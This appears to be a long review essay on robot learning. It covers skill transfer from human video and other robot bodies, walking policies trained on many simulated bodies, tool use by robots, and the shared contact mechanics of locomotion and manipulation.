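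The egg test shows this most clearly. No robot recording showed egg sorting, so the policy had to learn it from people who sorted eggs, and it learned more from them when its pretraining was more varied. This supports the prediction that a robot with many skills will learn the next one more easily. However, more combinations of scene and task presumably also meant more recordings, so the amount of data may have contributed.

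Kareer and colleagues also examined the policies' internal activity with t-SNE, which plots complex data on a flat map so that similar items tend to sit close together. Without robot pretraining, human and robot recordings formed separate groups. The groups overlapped more as pretraining became more varied. This overlap is consistent with the model representing a reaching hand and a reaching gripper similarly, but the map can't show whether it caused the transfer. Because the activity came from the vision-language backbone, it may also reflect what is in the scene more than how to move.

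The four tests mostly concern choosing what to do, because the robot data already contained the necessary movements. In a later version of the paper, Kareer and colleagues added a more dexterous task, sorting tools into a toolbox and latching its lids. Human data increased progress on this task by 59 percentage points, but the robot data again contained the individual movements and lacked only their combination.

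The policy learned more than a list of steps from people. For the spice rack and dresser, one part of the system chose the next step and another moved the arms. The robot did best when both parts had trained on human data. When only the part that chose the steps had, the robot misunderstood some of them. For example, when told to pick up a spice bottle, it picked up one that was already on the tray.

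For clearing a table, human data was useful in much the same way as data from another robot. The researchers trained a robot on 400 demonstrations recorded on a different one, a UR5 arm. Both these demonstrations and the human recordings improved its performance, but neither helped as much as data from the robot itself. On the egg and dresser tests, human data was nearly as useful as the robot's own.

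In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used far more human data and focused on finer hand movements. They pretrained a policy on 20,854 hours of first-person video, with software estimates of how each wrist and finger moved. They converted the finger movements into those of a robot hand with 22 separately controlled joint movements. They fine-tuned the policy on robot demonstrations of five tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. Four tasks had 100 demonstrations each, and the fifth, rolling up a shirt, had 20.

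With 1,000 hours of human video, the average task-completion score, which includes partial credit, was 0.30 out of 1. With 20,000 hours it was 0.71. The policy's error in predicting human hand movements also fell as the amount of video grew, following the formula

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

Zheng and colleagues define $D$ as hours of video, but the formula would then give a negative squared error beyond about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if $D$ is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, dropping by 0.002 with each doubling of the data. Even then, the trend has to level off at some point, because the error would otherwise reach zero at about 3 million hours.

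Learning from video how fingers move seems to have helped the robot use its own fingers, a kind of transfer that Kareer and colleagues' tests could not show. When Zheng and colleagues pretrained a version of the model to predict only wrist movements, it did poorly on all five tasks, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Better vision therefore can't explain all of the benefit.

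The policy could also learn a task from a single robot demonstration, but this required a closer match between human and robot data. The researchers first trained it on recordings of people and the robot doing the same 344 tabletop tasks, filmed with the same camera arrangement. About 50 hours came from people and 4 from the robot. They then gave it one robot demonstration of folding a shirt and 100 human ones, and it succeeded 88 percent of the time. It succeeded 55 percent of the time at unscrewing water bottles, with the same number of demonstrations for each of three bottles. Policies failed if their training left out either the large video collection or the matched recordings. Shirt folding was not completely unfamiliar, since the matched recordings included folding a towel, according to the web page for NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026).

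### Which differences more data can bridge

Yang, Finn and Sadigh studied which data helps with which differences between robots. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations from a target robot, mixed with recordings from other robots. In simulation, they separately tested changes in camera viewpoint, appearance, and the shape of the arm and gripper. They compared two ways to improve the added data, making it more varied and pairing it. To pair it, they recorded two robots doing the same task in the same scene and, in the strictest version, lined up the two recordings moment by moment.

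| Difference between robots | Gain from more varied data | Gain from pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint and appearance | 17 points on average | 6 points on average |
| Body shape | 2 points (from 42% to 44%) | 23 points on average |

Seeing a kitchen from many angles prepares a policy for a new angle, but training on many grippers in unrelated scenes apparently doesn't teach it how one gripper's movements correspond to another's. The paper also recommends choosing data from bodies that fill specific gaps relative to the target robot. But with fully paired recordings, that approach succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for varied bodies, so the choice seems to matter little.

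On real robots, adding paired recordings to Open X-Embodiment data also increased success by an average of 22.5 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 25 according to its main text. In another test, policies trained only on Bridge, a public robot dataset, failed completely at two of the dataset's tasks on the new robots. With paired recordings added, success reached 75 percent at best for putting a strawberry in a pot and 65 percent for stacking blocks, which requires more precision. These results are based on only five random starting arrangements.

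Yang, Finn and Sadigh's results seem to conflict with those of Kareer and colleagues, who found that varied pretraining was enough without deliberate pairing. However, Kareer and colleagues chose robot recordings of tasks similar to those in their human recordings, which is a loose form of pairing. Yang, Finn and Sadigh also used only three arms and two types of gripper for their simulated training data, and a policy may need data from many more bodies before it can learn what they have in common.

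XPENG Robotics' *Inside Fe0* describes another controlled experiment with a similar division between seeing and moving. The company recorded three hours of pick-and-place demonstrations on its humanoid, then trained policies with different amounts of additional data from people and other robots. Adding the full collection, which was almost 1,600 times as long as the humanoid's own recordings, reduced the error in predicting a teleoperator's actions by about 8 percent overall. The added data helped most with coping with new scenery, recognizing new objects and understanding relations such as "largest", and least with new kinds of movement, where a small amount of it increased the error.

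On the real humanoid, the policy trained without this data could do little beyond what its demonstrations showed. The policy trained with all of it could find unfamiliar objects, set things upright and push a cabinet door shut, but it could not make sliding movements, such as wiping a surface. Since the humanoid's own data contained no pushing, at least some of the movement skill must have come from other bodies. XPENG Robotics reports whether the policies passed each kind of test but gives no success rates. It attributes the failures to the recordings, which show what someone is trying to do but not the direction of force or the type of contact. This fits the failure at wiping, which requires steady pressure.

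### Walking with a thousand bodies

Walking is a better setting for testing very large numbers of bodies, because software can generate the bodies and a policy can train without cameras. Walking also has a different kind of goal, which concerns the robot's own motion: whatever its body, the robot should move at the requested speed without falling.

Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. The robots differed in size, in the lengths of their limbs, in how many knees each leg had and in how far their joints could turn. The researchers trained a specialist policy for each training robot by reinforcement learning, then trained one network to imitate the specialists. The network chooses an action

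$$a_t = \pi(s_t, \phi(e), v_t)$$

where $s_t$ stands for the sensor readings, $v_t$ is the requested velocity, and $\phi(e)$ is a description of the body $e$. For each joint, the network combines the readings with a description of that joint and its motor. It adds the results together to represent the whole body, then computes a command for each joint. This lets it control robots with different numbers of joints.

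Training on more robot bodies improved walking on bodies not used in training. The benefit leveled off at about 100 bodies for four-legged and six-legged robots but continued for humanoids. With only 5 percent of the training bodies, or about 40 robots, collecting more data soon stopped helping. The best policy, trained on 817 bodies, also worked on two real robots outside that set, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree H1, although it did better on the Go2. When the researchers restricted the movement of the Go2's right rear knee, the robot walked with a stable limp.

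There is less evidence that two-legged, four-legged and six-legged walking share anything. On a test set with all three kinds of robot, a policy trained on all of them earned two to five times as much reward as policies trained on one kind. This is roughly what one would expect without any transfer between kinds, because a policy that did well on a third of the robots and earned nothing on the others would get about a third of the reward. Testing whether four-legged data improves humanoid walking would be more informative. A t-SNE map of the network's activity also grouped robots by kind, and Ai, Dai and colleagues found the patterns across kinds less clear than those within them.

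Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) describes a policy trained on 100,000 simulated bodies. The policy starts without an accurate description of its body, so it has to infer what it is controlling from how the body responds. Skild AI tested it on robots that were not in the training data, then altered those robots. After engineers removed a four-legged robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began to walk by swinging its thighs farther. A policy trained for only one robot flipped over in the same situation. When the engineers locked a leg at the knee, the robot tipped forward at first, but within two or three seconds it had shifted its weight and was walking on the other three. A robot with jammed wheels switched from rolling to walking, and went back to rolling when the wheels were freed. Skild AI gives no success rates, so it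 is unclear how reliably the policy adapts.

### One skill, or quick identification of the body?

A policy could adapt like this without having a general walking skill. It might recognize its body, then use a controller that it had learned for that body alone. After a series of sensor readings and commands, which can be called the history $h$, the probability that the robot has body $e$ is

$$P(e \mid h) \propto P(e) \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, e)$$

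$P(e)$ is how common body $e$ was in training, and each term in the product is the probability that body $e$ would have responded as the robot did. A few seconds of movement could rule out most candidate bodies. The network would then amount to many separate walking controllers and a way to choose between them.

In one test, Skild AI's engineers started the policy while a four-legged robot was standing on two legs. The policy controlled it like a small humanoid, but the robot had no feet or ankle motors for balance, so it fell. With the failed attempts included in the policy's input, the robot succeeded on the third try.

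Other results are hard to explain if the network only chooses from a fixed set of stored controllers. When the engineers attached stilts to a robot, its legs were longer relative to its body than any in the training data, so no stored controller would have fit exactly. The robot took a few unsteady steps and then walked normally. In Ai, Dai and colleagues' experiment, training on about 100 four-legged bodies was enough for good performance on others that varied in several ways at once. This suggests that the network learned how walking changes with the body.

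Identification and shared skill can also work together. In the human experiments on structural learning, people who had practiced with many rotations only had to find the angle of a new one. Similarly, a walking policy may learn how a gait should depend on leg length or the range of a knee, and then only need to estimate those quantities for the robot it controls. It would then know how to move a family of bodies, though it is less clear how wide such families are. Researchers could find out by training one policy on two-legged and six-legged robots, then measuring how much less four-legged data it needs than a policy trained from scratch.

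### What each new robot still needs

None of the manipulation policies discussed here was tested on a robot completely absent from its training data. Yang, Finn and Sadigh consider transfer without any data from the target robot "impractically difficult". Walking policies can transfer this way, but in every test Ai, Dai and colleagues gave theirs a description of the robot's joints and limbs, which they generated from its design file.

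Some parts of a manipulation policy also remain specific to one body. The EgoScale policy shares its vision-language backbone, main action network and wrist movements across robots, but each additional robot needs its own small networks to convert its joint readings into a common form and produce commands for its hand. Zheng and colleagues added these networks for a Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands, and they also had to include recordings from the G1 in training. Pretraining on human data increased the success rate on two tasks by more than 30 percentage points over a policy trained on the same G1 data without that pretraining.

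For each robot, engineers also have to position the cameras, set up the motor controllers that carry out the policy's commands, and make sure the robot stays within safe limits. This work has little to do with what the policy has learned.

Contact is probably the hardest part to carry over. A video doesn't show how hard a person squeezes, and fingers with different padding or stiffness need different amounts of force even when they follow the same path. A company that replaces its robots' grippers can probably keep much of what its policy has learned about recognizing objects and ordering the steps of a task. It will probably still need to record new demonstrations for work that depends on precise contact, such as inserting a plug or wiping a surface.

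## Tool use

To use tools, a robot needs to control its arm and judge which objects will do the job. A stick in effect lengthens the arm, so controlling it is a mild case of transferring a skill to a different body, and a policy that copes with longer arms should also cope with sticks. But someone who can't find a hammer and picks up a shoe has also worked out that the heel is hard and heavy enough to drive a nail. A robot may not learn that kind of judgment from handling objects.

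### What counts as a tool

Researchers who study animals have argued for decades about what counts as tool use. Their most influential definition comes from a 1980 book by Benjamin Beck. For Beck, an animal uses a tool when it holds or carries an unattached object, uses it to change another object, another animal or its own body more efficiently, and is responsible for orienting the object properly. *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use* quotes Beck as having "not been totally successful" after 15 years of trying to define tool use.

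St. Amant and Horton (2007), in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, found Beck's definition too narrow in some places and too loose in others. It excludes a gorilla that tests the depth of a pond with a stick, because the gorilla changes only what it knows. It includes a chimpanzee that puts on a researcher's lost hat, because the chimpanzee changes its own condition, though few people would call the hat a tool. They define tool use as controlling a freely manipulable object either to change a target through a "dynamic mechanical interaction", such as hitting or scraping, or to affect the flow of information, as the gorilla does.

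Dani and Ramsey point out in *Tool Use Beyond Humans* that the classic definitions all involve a user, a tool, and a target that the tool acts on. A robot holding a cup in its gripper is doing ordinary manipulation, because the gripper is part of its body and the cup isn't acting on a target. If the robot scoops rice with the cup, the cup is a tool and the rice is its target. Carrying objects in the cup is a borderline case. St. Amant and Horton exclude actions that only place objects in a fixed relationship, while Qin, Brawer and Scassellati, in *Robot tool use* (2023), define tool use for robots in a way that deliberately includes moving things in a container.

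A robot that presses an air fryer button with its hand is not using a tool under any of these definitions, but it would be if it pressed the button with a chopstick. Beck excluded a similar case, a rat pressing a lever for food, because the lever is fixed to the box and the rat doesn't carry it. St. Amant and Horton would accept an attached object if the user could move it freely, but a button only goes in and out. π0.7's results with an air fryer are therefore evidence about manipulation, not tool use, even though people may call an air fryer a kitchen tool.

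A robot that sweeps a block into a bowl with a banana is using a tool under every definition, because it holds the banana, can turn it any way, and moves the block with it. None of the definitions depend on what a banana is normally used for.

Meeting the definition of tool use does not require much intelligence. Dani and Ramsey describe a 2011 experiment in which woodpecker finches that dig out grubs with cactus spines did no better at physical problems than finches that don't use tools. Robots can also use tools without much intelligence. Qin and colleagues distinguish a robot programmed to cut pizza with one particular knife from a robot that adjusts its movements to different knives. Only the second robot's tool use is much evidence of general skill, so the informative tests use unfamiliar tools.

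### Two accounts of how people use tools

On one account, the brain treats a tool in the hand as part of the body. The best-known evidence comes from Atsushi Iriki and colleagues, who in 1996 trained macaques to pull in food with a rake. They recorded from brain cells that respond both to touch on the hand and to things the monkey sees near the hand. After the monkeys had used the rake, some of these cells also responded to things near any part of the rake. Holding the rake without using it did not have this effect. Another possible explanation is that the monkeys were paying attention to the far end of the rake because the food was there.

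Cardinali and colleagues (2009) looked for a similar change in people's movements. After volunteers had picked up objects with a long mechanical grabber, their bare-handed reaches for objects accelerated less and had lower top speeds than before they used it. The volunteers also judged touches on the elbow and fingertip to be farther apart. Both changes make sense if the brain had begun to treat the arm as longer.

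The psychologist François Osiurak and colleagues argue instead that people use tools by reasoning about mechanical properties, such as which materials are hard enough to cut others. In their account, people work out how the tool should act on its target, and ordinary motor control then produces the movement.

Mechanical reasoning seems to be separate from control of the hand and from memory of what tools are for, at least in adults. Part of the evidence comes from patients who have lost one of these abilities and kept another. Some people with damage to the left side of the brain can reach and grasp normally but can't work out how to use a tool, even an unfamiliar one whose shape makes its purpose fairly clear. People with optic ataxia have roughly the opposite problem. They know how to use an object but misjudge their reach toward it. People with semantic dementia often forget what everyday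 tools are for, yet many can still solve mechanical problems with new ones. These patients all learned to use tools long before their illness or injury, however, so this evidence can't show whether practice at handling objects helped the reasoning develop.

The two accounts make different predictions about robots. If a tool is mainly an extension of the body, a policy that is good at manipulation should adapt quickly to each new tool, and the tools that change the arm's length or weight the most should be the hardest to use. If tool use depends on mechanical reasoning, skill at manipulation won't be enough, and the policy should improve a great deal when someone tells it which part of the tool to use and how. Both accounts could be partly right, since a robot that knows exactly how to use a hammer must still be able to swing it.

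### A stick as an extra link

The body-extension account is easy to work out for the flat, two-segment arm in the comparison of robot bodies. Its segments have length $\ell$, and its shoulder and elbow angles are $q_1$ and $q_2$. Suppose that the gripper rigidly holds a stick of length $d$ at an angle $\varphi$ to the forearm. The tip of the stick is then at

$$x = \ell\cos q_1 + \ell\cos(q_1+q_2) + d\cos(q_1+q_2+\varphi)$$

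$$y = \ell\sin q_1 + \ell\sin(q_1+q_2) + d\sin(q_1+q_2+\varphi)$$

With a rigid grip, $d$ and $\varphi$ don't change during the movement. The arm still has only two joints to control, so a controller can find the joint angles for a tip position the same way it finds them for a gripper position.

If a robot's upper arm and forearm are each 30 centimeters long, holding a 20-centimeter stick in line with the forearm effectively extends the forearm to 50 centimeters. At a shoulder angle of 30 degrees and an elbow angle of 60, the tip of the stick is 20 centimeters beyond the gripper. To put the tip where the gripper was, the arm needs a shoulder angle of about −9 degrees and an elbow angle of about 103. The controller needs only the length of the stick and the angle of the grip, and a robot can measure both with a camera.

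The same formula applies to a stick, a spoon, and a knife held by the blade, but it can't help a robot choose which of them to pick up. It also requires the point that counts as the tool's end to be specified beforehand, and some tools have several candidates. A hammer, for example, can strike with its head, pull with its claw, or push with its handle.

The geometry also leaves out force. To push sideways with 10 newtons, the bare forearm needs a torque of 3 newton-meters at the elbow. Pushing equally hard with the tip of the stick takes 5 newton-meters, and the stick twists against the fingers with a torque of 2 newton-meters. If the stick slips, the grip angle changes and the calculated position of the tip is wrong. Qin and colleagues consider the need to produce the right force at the tool, instead of at the gripper, one of the things that separate tool use from other manipulation. The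 amount of force a task needs also depends on what the tool and the target are made of, which the geometry doesn't include.

### Choosing a tool

Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HumanoidToolBench*, tested choosing a tool separately from using it. A simulated humanoid had to push an out-of-reach ball, hook a ball and pull it closer, or break two blocks of ice. In the harder version of each task, the table also held a decoy that lacked the necessary property, such as a stick that was too short, a stick without a hook, or, for the ice, a plunger. Seven policies learned from the same 3,003 demonstrations. Of the two strongest, GR00T N1.7 touched the right tool first in 87 percent of attempts without a decoy and 77 percent with one, while FastWAM did so in 88 and 75 percent.

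Unfamiliar tools were also a problem. The researchers trained another copy of GR00T N1.7 on scenes without decoys, then tested it on scenes with them. It touched the right stick first 85 percent of the time when that stick had appeared in training, and 74 percent when it hadn't. For hooks, the rate fell from 59 to 36 percent. With 100 attempts in each condition, the drop for sticks could be chance, but the drop for hooks is unlikely to be. The new hooks could do the same job as the old ones and mainly looked different, which suggests that the policy had partly learned to recognize particular hooks.

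The same policy broke the ice 77 percent of the time with the proper instruction and 84 percent of the time with "The weather is nice today". Each training scene had only one task, so the policy could do well without using the instruction. Success with a familiar hammer in a familiar scene is therefore poor evidence that a policy has learned what the hammer is for.

The robot also failed many tasks after picking up the right tool. In scenes without a decoy, the main version of GR00T N1.7 lifted the right tool in 90 percent of attempts and touched the target with it in 80 percent, but completed only 36 percent of the tasks. Half of the tasks also required walking. In the videos that Jang and colleagues reviewed, the robot often gripped the tool in a way that kept the working end from meeting the target properly.

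### Knowing which part to use

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the two accounts in *A²-VLA*, using a real two-armed robot on three tasks: moving a keyring from one peg to another, cutting through sand and putting the cut portion in a bowl, and lifting a plate onto a higher level of a rack. For each task, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 5 to 12 tools, with ten demonstrations per tool, then tested it on those tools and on new ones.

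They also trained versions of π0.5 that received 12 numbers describing the position and direction of the tool's working part, such as where the end of a hook was and which way it opened. In one version people supplied these descriptions, and in another an AI agent worked them out. A fourth system had no robot policy. Instead, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, moved the robot's wrist directly.

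| What controlled the robot | Success with familiar tools | Success with new tools |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 22.0% | 4.7% |
| π0.5 with working parts described by people | 54.0% | 47.3% |
| π0.5 with working parts described by an AI agent | 46.0% | 35.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra directly | 26.7% | 25.0% |

When the tools changed, π0.5's success rate fell by nearly four-fifths without a description and by about an eighth with descriptions from people. Each figure for π0.5 comes from 150 trials, so the smaller drop could easily be due to chance.

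The description is the extra-link calculation in three dimensions. As the arm moves, software combines the wrist's position with the tool's shape to locate the working part. Once something outside the policy had identified that part, the policy could mostly move the tool as it had moved others. This fits the body-extension account of how to move a tool, but the policy's failure to find the right end point on its own is what the reasoning account predicts. The descriptions may not be the only reason for the result, because A²-VLA also adds artificially altered demonstrations and an extra training objective to make the policy follow the descriptions.

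The AI agent, which also ran on GPT-6 Astra, found the working part of each tool by trial and error, testing its guesses on a simulated copy it had built. With one hook, its first choice of contact point missed the ring. Its second let the ring slide off because the hook was tilted forward, and its third held the ring throughout the lift. In simulation, movements based on the agent's final choices succeeded 86.1 percent of the time, compared with 37.8 percent when GPT-6 Astra answered without this process. On the keyring task, increasing the number of example tools from one to five raised average success with new tools from 56.2 to 81.3 percent, and success with the worst new tool from zero to 78.7 percent.

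Knowing which part of a tool to use isn't always enough. *FuncBridge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in simulation to hit a target with a hammer, a pickaxe, a T-shaped object and a mustard bottle, then tested them with a scoop, a shoe and a book. An ordinary policy hit the target only 9 percent of the time, even though its input marked the point on the tool that should make contact. Also supplying the path that several points on the tool should follow raised success to 49 percent.

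Those paths came from recorded strikes with the test tools, so they already contained much of the answer. The full FuncBridge system, which uses a separate network to predict the path, succeeded 36 percent of the time. When GPT-6 Astra also had to choose the contact point, the rate was 31 percent, with errors such as choosing the top side of a book. The scoop, shoe and book were absent from the robot demonstrations, but the network that predicts paths learned from a larger collection of videos, which may have included them.

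### The brush, the banana and the dustpan

In the A²-VLA and FuncBridge tests, researchers added something to the policy to help it with new tools. Generalist AI reports that GEN-1.5 could improvise without such help. The company fine-tuned the model on five minutes of recorded demonstrations of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave the robot other objects in place of the brush.

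Without any instructions in words, the robot used a banana to sweep the block into the bowl, much as it would have used the brush. With a dustpan, it used a method the demonstrations had not shown, getting the block onto the dustpan in a variety of ways, then lifting the dustpan and tipping the block into the bowl.

Generalist AI checked whether the model had seen this task before by searching descriptions of 1,891,392 scenes for the closest matches in its pretraining data. The company says the closest examples bear little resemblance to the task and that, to the best of its knowledge, the data contains no dustpan used this way. It provides example videos for the banana and the dustpan but no success rates, and the averages it reports for ten short tasks don't measure how well the model swaps tools.

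The banana is the weaker evidence of the two. It is long, easy to hold and able to push a block, so a policy that ignored the change of tool and repeated the sweeping motion might also succeed. The extra-link formula covers this case almost completely.

The robot swept with the brush but lifted and tipped with the dustpan, so it wasn't just repeating the brush's motion. But people normally use a dustpan in much the same way, and the pretraining recordings, some of which come from homes, may well show people emptying dustpans into bins or tipping food off chopping boards. The model could have combined familiar movements like these with the goal it had learned from the brush. That would still be useful, and it would require the model to connect a flat, rimmed object with scooping, but it is a lesser ability than working out how to use an unfamiliar tool from its shape.

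Generalist AI also found that this kind of improvisation was stronger with fewer fine-tuning steps, which suggests that it comes from pretraining and that practice with one tool can suppress it. A more revealing test would use a dustpan with a barrier across its front edge, which could push but not scoop. A robot that still tried to scoop would be relying on what dustpans are usually for. Offering several objects at once would also test whether the robot can choose a suitable one, which the experiment as described does not.

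### Letting a language model do the reasoning

Earlier systems explicitly separated reasoning from motor control. In RoboTool, which Mengdi Xu, Peide Huang and colleagues built in 2023, the language model GPT-4 read a description of the scene, chose objects to use as tools, and wrote a program that called ready-made movement skills. In one test, a four-legged robot used a surfboard to bridge the gap between two sofas. GPT-4 produced the plan to use the surfboard as a bridge, and separate controllers moved the robot. This division resembles the one in Osiurak's account.

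Planning well does little for a robot that can't control its movements well. *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated two-armed robot problems with no obvious solution, such as picking up a bank card that lies flat on a table. One solution is to push the card over the edge first. A language model that knew the exact position of every object solved 60.8 percent of the basic problems when the simulator carried out its chosen actions perfectly, but only 7 percent when a human-written controller did.

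Robot policies had the opposite weakness. After fine-tuning on human demonstrations, π0 solved 13.4 percent of the basic problems and 9.3 percent of variations in which a small change blocked the usual solution or added misleading objects. GPT-6 Astra, which chose the arm movements itself and wasn't trained on these demonstrations, solved 35 percent of the basic problems and 27.7 percent of the variations. Some variations require movements that the demonstrations never showed, such as scooping, so not all of π0's failures on the variations are failures of reasoning.

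In the A²-VLA tests, too, GPT-6 Astra did much better than unaided π0.5 with new tools. A model that hasn't learned its movements from the familiar tools loses less performance when the tools change. Astra still succeeded only about a quarter of the time, well below π0.5 with descriptions from people, which suggests that its control of the arm limited it more than the change of tools did.

### A third skill, or two joined together?

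In the A²-VLA tests, tool use looks like manipulation combined with physical reasoning rather than a third skill beside manipulation and locomotion. Once the working part of a new tool was identified for the policy, it recovered most of the performance it had lost from changing tools, so much of what it had learned about moving one tool carried over to others. If tool use were a separate skill, the policy should still have needed a lot of practice with each new kind of tool.

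Mechanical reasoning and movement skill do not have to be in separate programs. GEN-1.5 is a single model that learned mainly from recordings of physical work, and if its dustpan result holds up, it acquired some mechanical judgment along with its movements. Varied manipulation might then teach mechanical reasoning, which would favor the claim that physical intelligence is a single competence. A direct test would be to train a model on a large amount of bare-handed manipulation, with every recording of tools removed, and then count how many demonstrations it needs to use its first tool.

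There is much less evidence about force. Pushing a ball, hooking a ring and sweeping a block all tolerate a fairly wide range of forces, and even the sand-cutting and ice-breaking tests score only whether the robot finished. Planing wood or tightening a small screw without stripping it requires more precise force, and the right amount depends on the material as well as the tool. A robot that knows where the edge of a plane is would still not know how hard to press, so skills like these may need more practice of their own.

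## Walking and handling objects in one model

A robot planing wood has to press hard enough to cut, and a robot crossing an icy path has to push off without slipping. Both tasks depend on forces at the points where the robot touches something else. This similarity is the basis for an argument that walking and handling objects are a single skill:

1. Walking and handling objects both mean using contact forces to move something that has no motor of its own.
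2. The same equations describe both, with the same limit on friction.
3. A policy has to learn those equations, in some form, to do either task well.
4. What it learns about them from one task will help with the other.

If all four statements are true, practice at walking should make a robot better with its hands.

### The mechanics of contact

Engineers usually write the motion of a robot that is touching things as

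$$M(q)\,\ddot q + h = S^\top \tau + J^\top \lambda$$

Here $q$ lists the positions of everything that moves, and $\ddot q$ lists the matching accelerations. For a walking robot, $q$ contains the angle of each joint, plus six numbers for the location and orientation of the trunk. The mass matrix $M(q)$, which depends on the robot's pose, gives the force needed to produce each acceleration. The term $h$ covers gravity and the effects of parts already moving, such as a swinging leg. The motors supply the torques $\tau$, and $S$ picks out the positions that have motors, so $S^\top\tau$ is zero for the others. The contact forces are listed in $\lambda$. $J$ relates changes in $q$ to movement at the points of contact, so $J^\top\lambda$ is the effect of the contact forces on each position.

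No motor acts directly on the six trunk numbers, so for them the equation reduces to

$$(M\ddot q + h)_{\text{trunk}} = (J^\top\lambda)_{\text{trunk}}$$

A robot can twist its trunk by swinging its limbs, but only contact forces can hold it up or carry it forward. When a hand turns a jar, the six numbers for position and orientation describe the jar rather than the trunk. Like the trunk, the jar has no motor of its own, and the fingers can move it only by pressing on it.

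Johnson, Burden and Koditschek (2015), in *A Hybrid Systems Model for Simple Manipulation and Self-Manipulation Systems*, describe legged movement and object handling with one formal model. They call legged movement "self-manipulation" because the robot uses contact to move its own body. Their model leaves out bouncing, since a walking robot's feet usually need to stay on the ground and a hand's fingers on the object. *Non-impulsive Contact-Implicit Motion Planning for Morpho-functional Loco-manipulation* (2024) uses a single calculation to plan how a snake robot with 11 joints can push a box while pushing against the ground, with both sets of forces obeying the same rules.

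One of those rules limits friction. A contact can push but not pull, and its sideways force $\lambda_T$ can't exceed the friction coefficient $\mu$ times the force pressing the surfaces together, $\lambda_N$:

$$\|\lambda_T\| \le \mu\,\lambda_N$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5 and two fingers hold a 1-kilogram jar from opposite sides. The jar weighs 9.8 newtons, and each finger can support at most half the force it presses with. Each finger therefore has to press with at least 9.8 newtons, or the jar will slip. With the same $\mu$, a 50-kilogram robot standing on flat ground presses down with 490 newtons, so it can push itself sideways with at most 245 newtons, which limits its acceleration to 4.9 meters per second squared. If it tries to start or stop any faster, its feet will slide.

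Fingers on opposite sides of a jar can double the available friction by squeezing twice as hard, but feet on flat ground have nothing to squeeze, and the force pressing them down averages out to the robot's weight. A robot can overcome this limit by holding on to something. *Generating Continuous Motion and Force Plans in Real-Time for Legged Mobile Manipulation* (2021) includes the force at the hand in the friction limit for a legged robot with an arm. If the 50-kilogram robot pulls horizontally on a fixed rail with 100 newtons, it can accelerate itself with up to 345 newtons.

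### From the same equations to the same skill

Two tasks can follow the same equations and still require very different solutions. Newton's laws describe both billiards and docking a spacecraft, but we wouldn't expect a good billiards player to be able to dock a spacecraft.

A policy also doesn't need the equations in general form, because it only has to produce good actions in the situations it encounters. The ANYmal walking policy controls one robot, whose limbs have the same lengths and nearly the same weights every day. Training can build those values into the network without teaching it how movement depends on mass or length in general. A policy trained on many simulated bodies is more likely to learn that relationship, but it still controls one body at a time, and that body rarely changes.

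Objects vary much more. A robot clearing a kitchen may lift a full kettle, then a wine glass, then a wet sponge, and each has a different mass, shape and friction. Soft objects also take far more numbers to describe. A simple model of a shirt as 1,000 connected points has 3,000 position coordinates that no motor drives directly, compared with six for the robot's trunk. Johnson and colleagues assume rigid bodies, so their model doesn't cover shirts.

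The time available for corrections differs too. A standing robot behaves roughly like a pole balanced on its end. If its center of mass is at height $\ell$ and has drifted a distance $x$ from above the point of support, then

$$\ddot x = \frac{g}{\ell}\,x$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The drift grows exponentially, and with the center of mass one meter up it eventually doubles about every 0.22 seconds. π0.7 usually makes a new plan every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Over that time, an uncorrected drift would grow by a factor of about 2.6 to 4.8. A shirt on a table just stays where it is while the policy plans. Some handling is less forgiving, though, and a slipping glass may leave even less time than a stumble.

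Walking and handling also tend to rely on different senses and training methods, but none of these differences rules out shared learning. A network might learn from walking that a contact slips when the sideways force gets too large, and use this when gripping a glass. The equations make such transfer possible, but only experiments can show whether it happens.

### Layers in robots that do both

Robots that both walk and handle objects often have separate layers of control. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model for the company's humanoid that has three:

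| Layer | Speed | Main inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Slower than the others | Images and language | Goals for System 1 |
| System 1 | 200 times a second | Cameras, fingertip touch sensors and joint readings | Target positions for every joint |
| System 0 | 1,000 times a second | Joint readings and movement of the trunk | Motor commands |

System 0 keeps the robot balanced and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. It has 10 million parameters, about 1/300 as many as the vision-language network that π0 starts from. It learned to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement entirely in simulation, with over 200,000 copies running in parallel.

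Figure argues for controlling a robot's whole body together because lifting something changes its balance and taking a step changes what it can reach. Older systems walked, stopped, steadied themselves and then reached, with a different controller for each stage. In a four-minute demonstration, Figure's Helix 02 performed 61 actions while unloading and reloading a dishwasher. When its hands were full, it shut a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure doesn't give a success rate for this task.

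This is a good argument for coordination, but coordination doesn't require shared skill. A rally driver and co-driver coordinate closely without learning each other's jobs. Similarly, a robot's legs can support its arms well even if practice at walking hasn't improved its arm control.

The layers count against the strictest version of the one-model claim, because Figure trained System 0 separately. They are weak evidence for or against a single competence. Figure divides the layers by speed, not by limb, and System 1 controls both the legs and the individual fingers. It could use the same skills for both or almost entirely separate ones. System 0 also controls the whole body, but without input from cameras or touch sensors, so anything it shares between arms and legs mainly concerns how the robot moves, not the objects it handles.

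Skild AI also divides its model into a slower and a faster layer, then fine-tunes and distills it for particular uses. Distillation trains one network, usually a smaller one, to imitate another, so customers' robots may run different networks derived from the same model.

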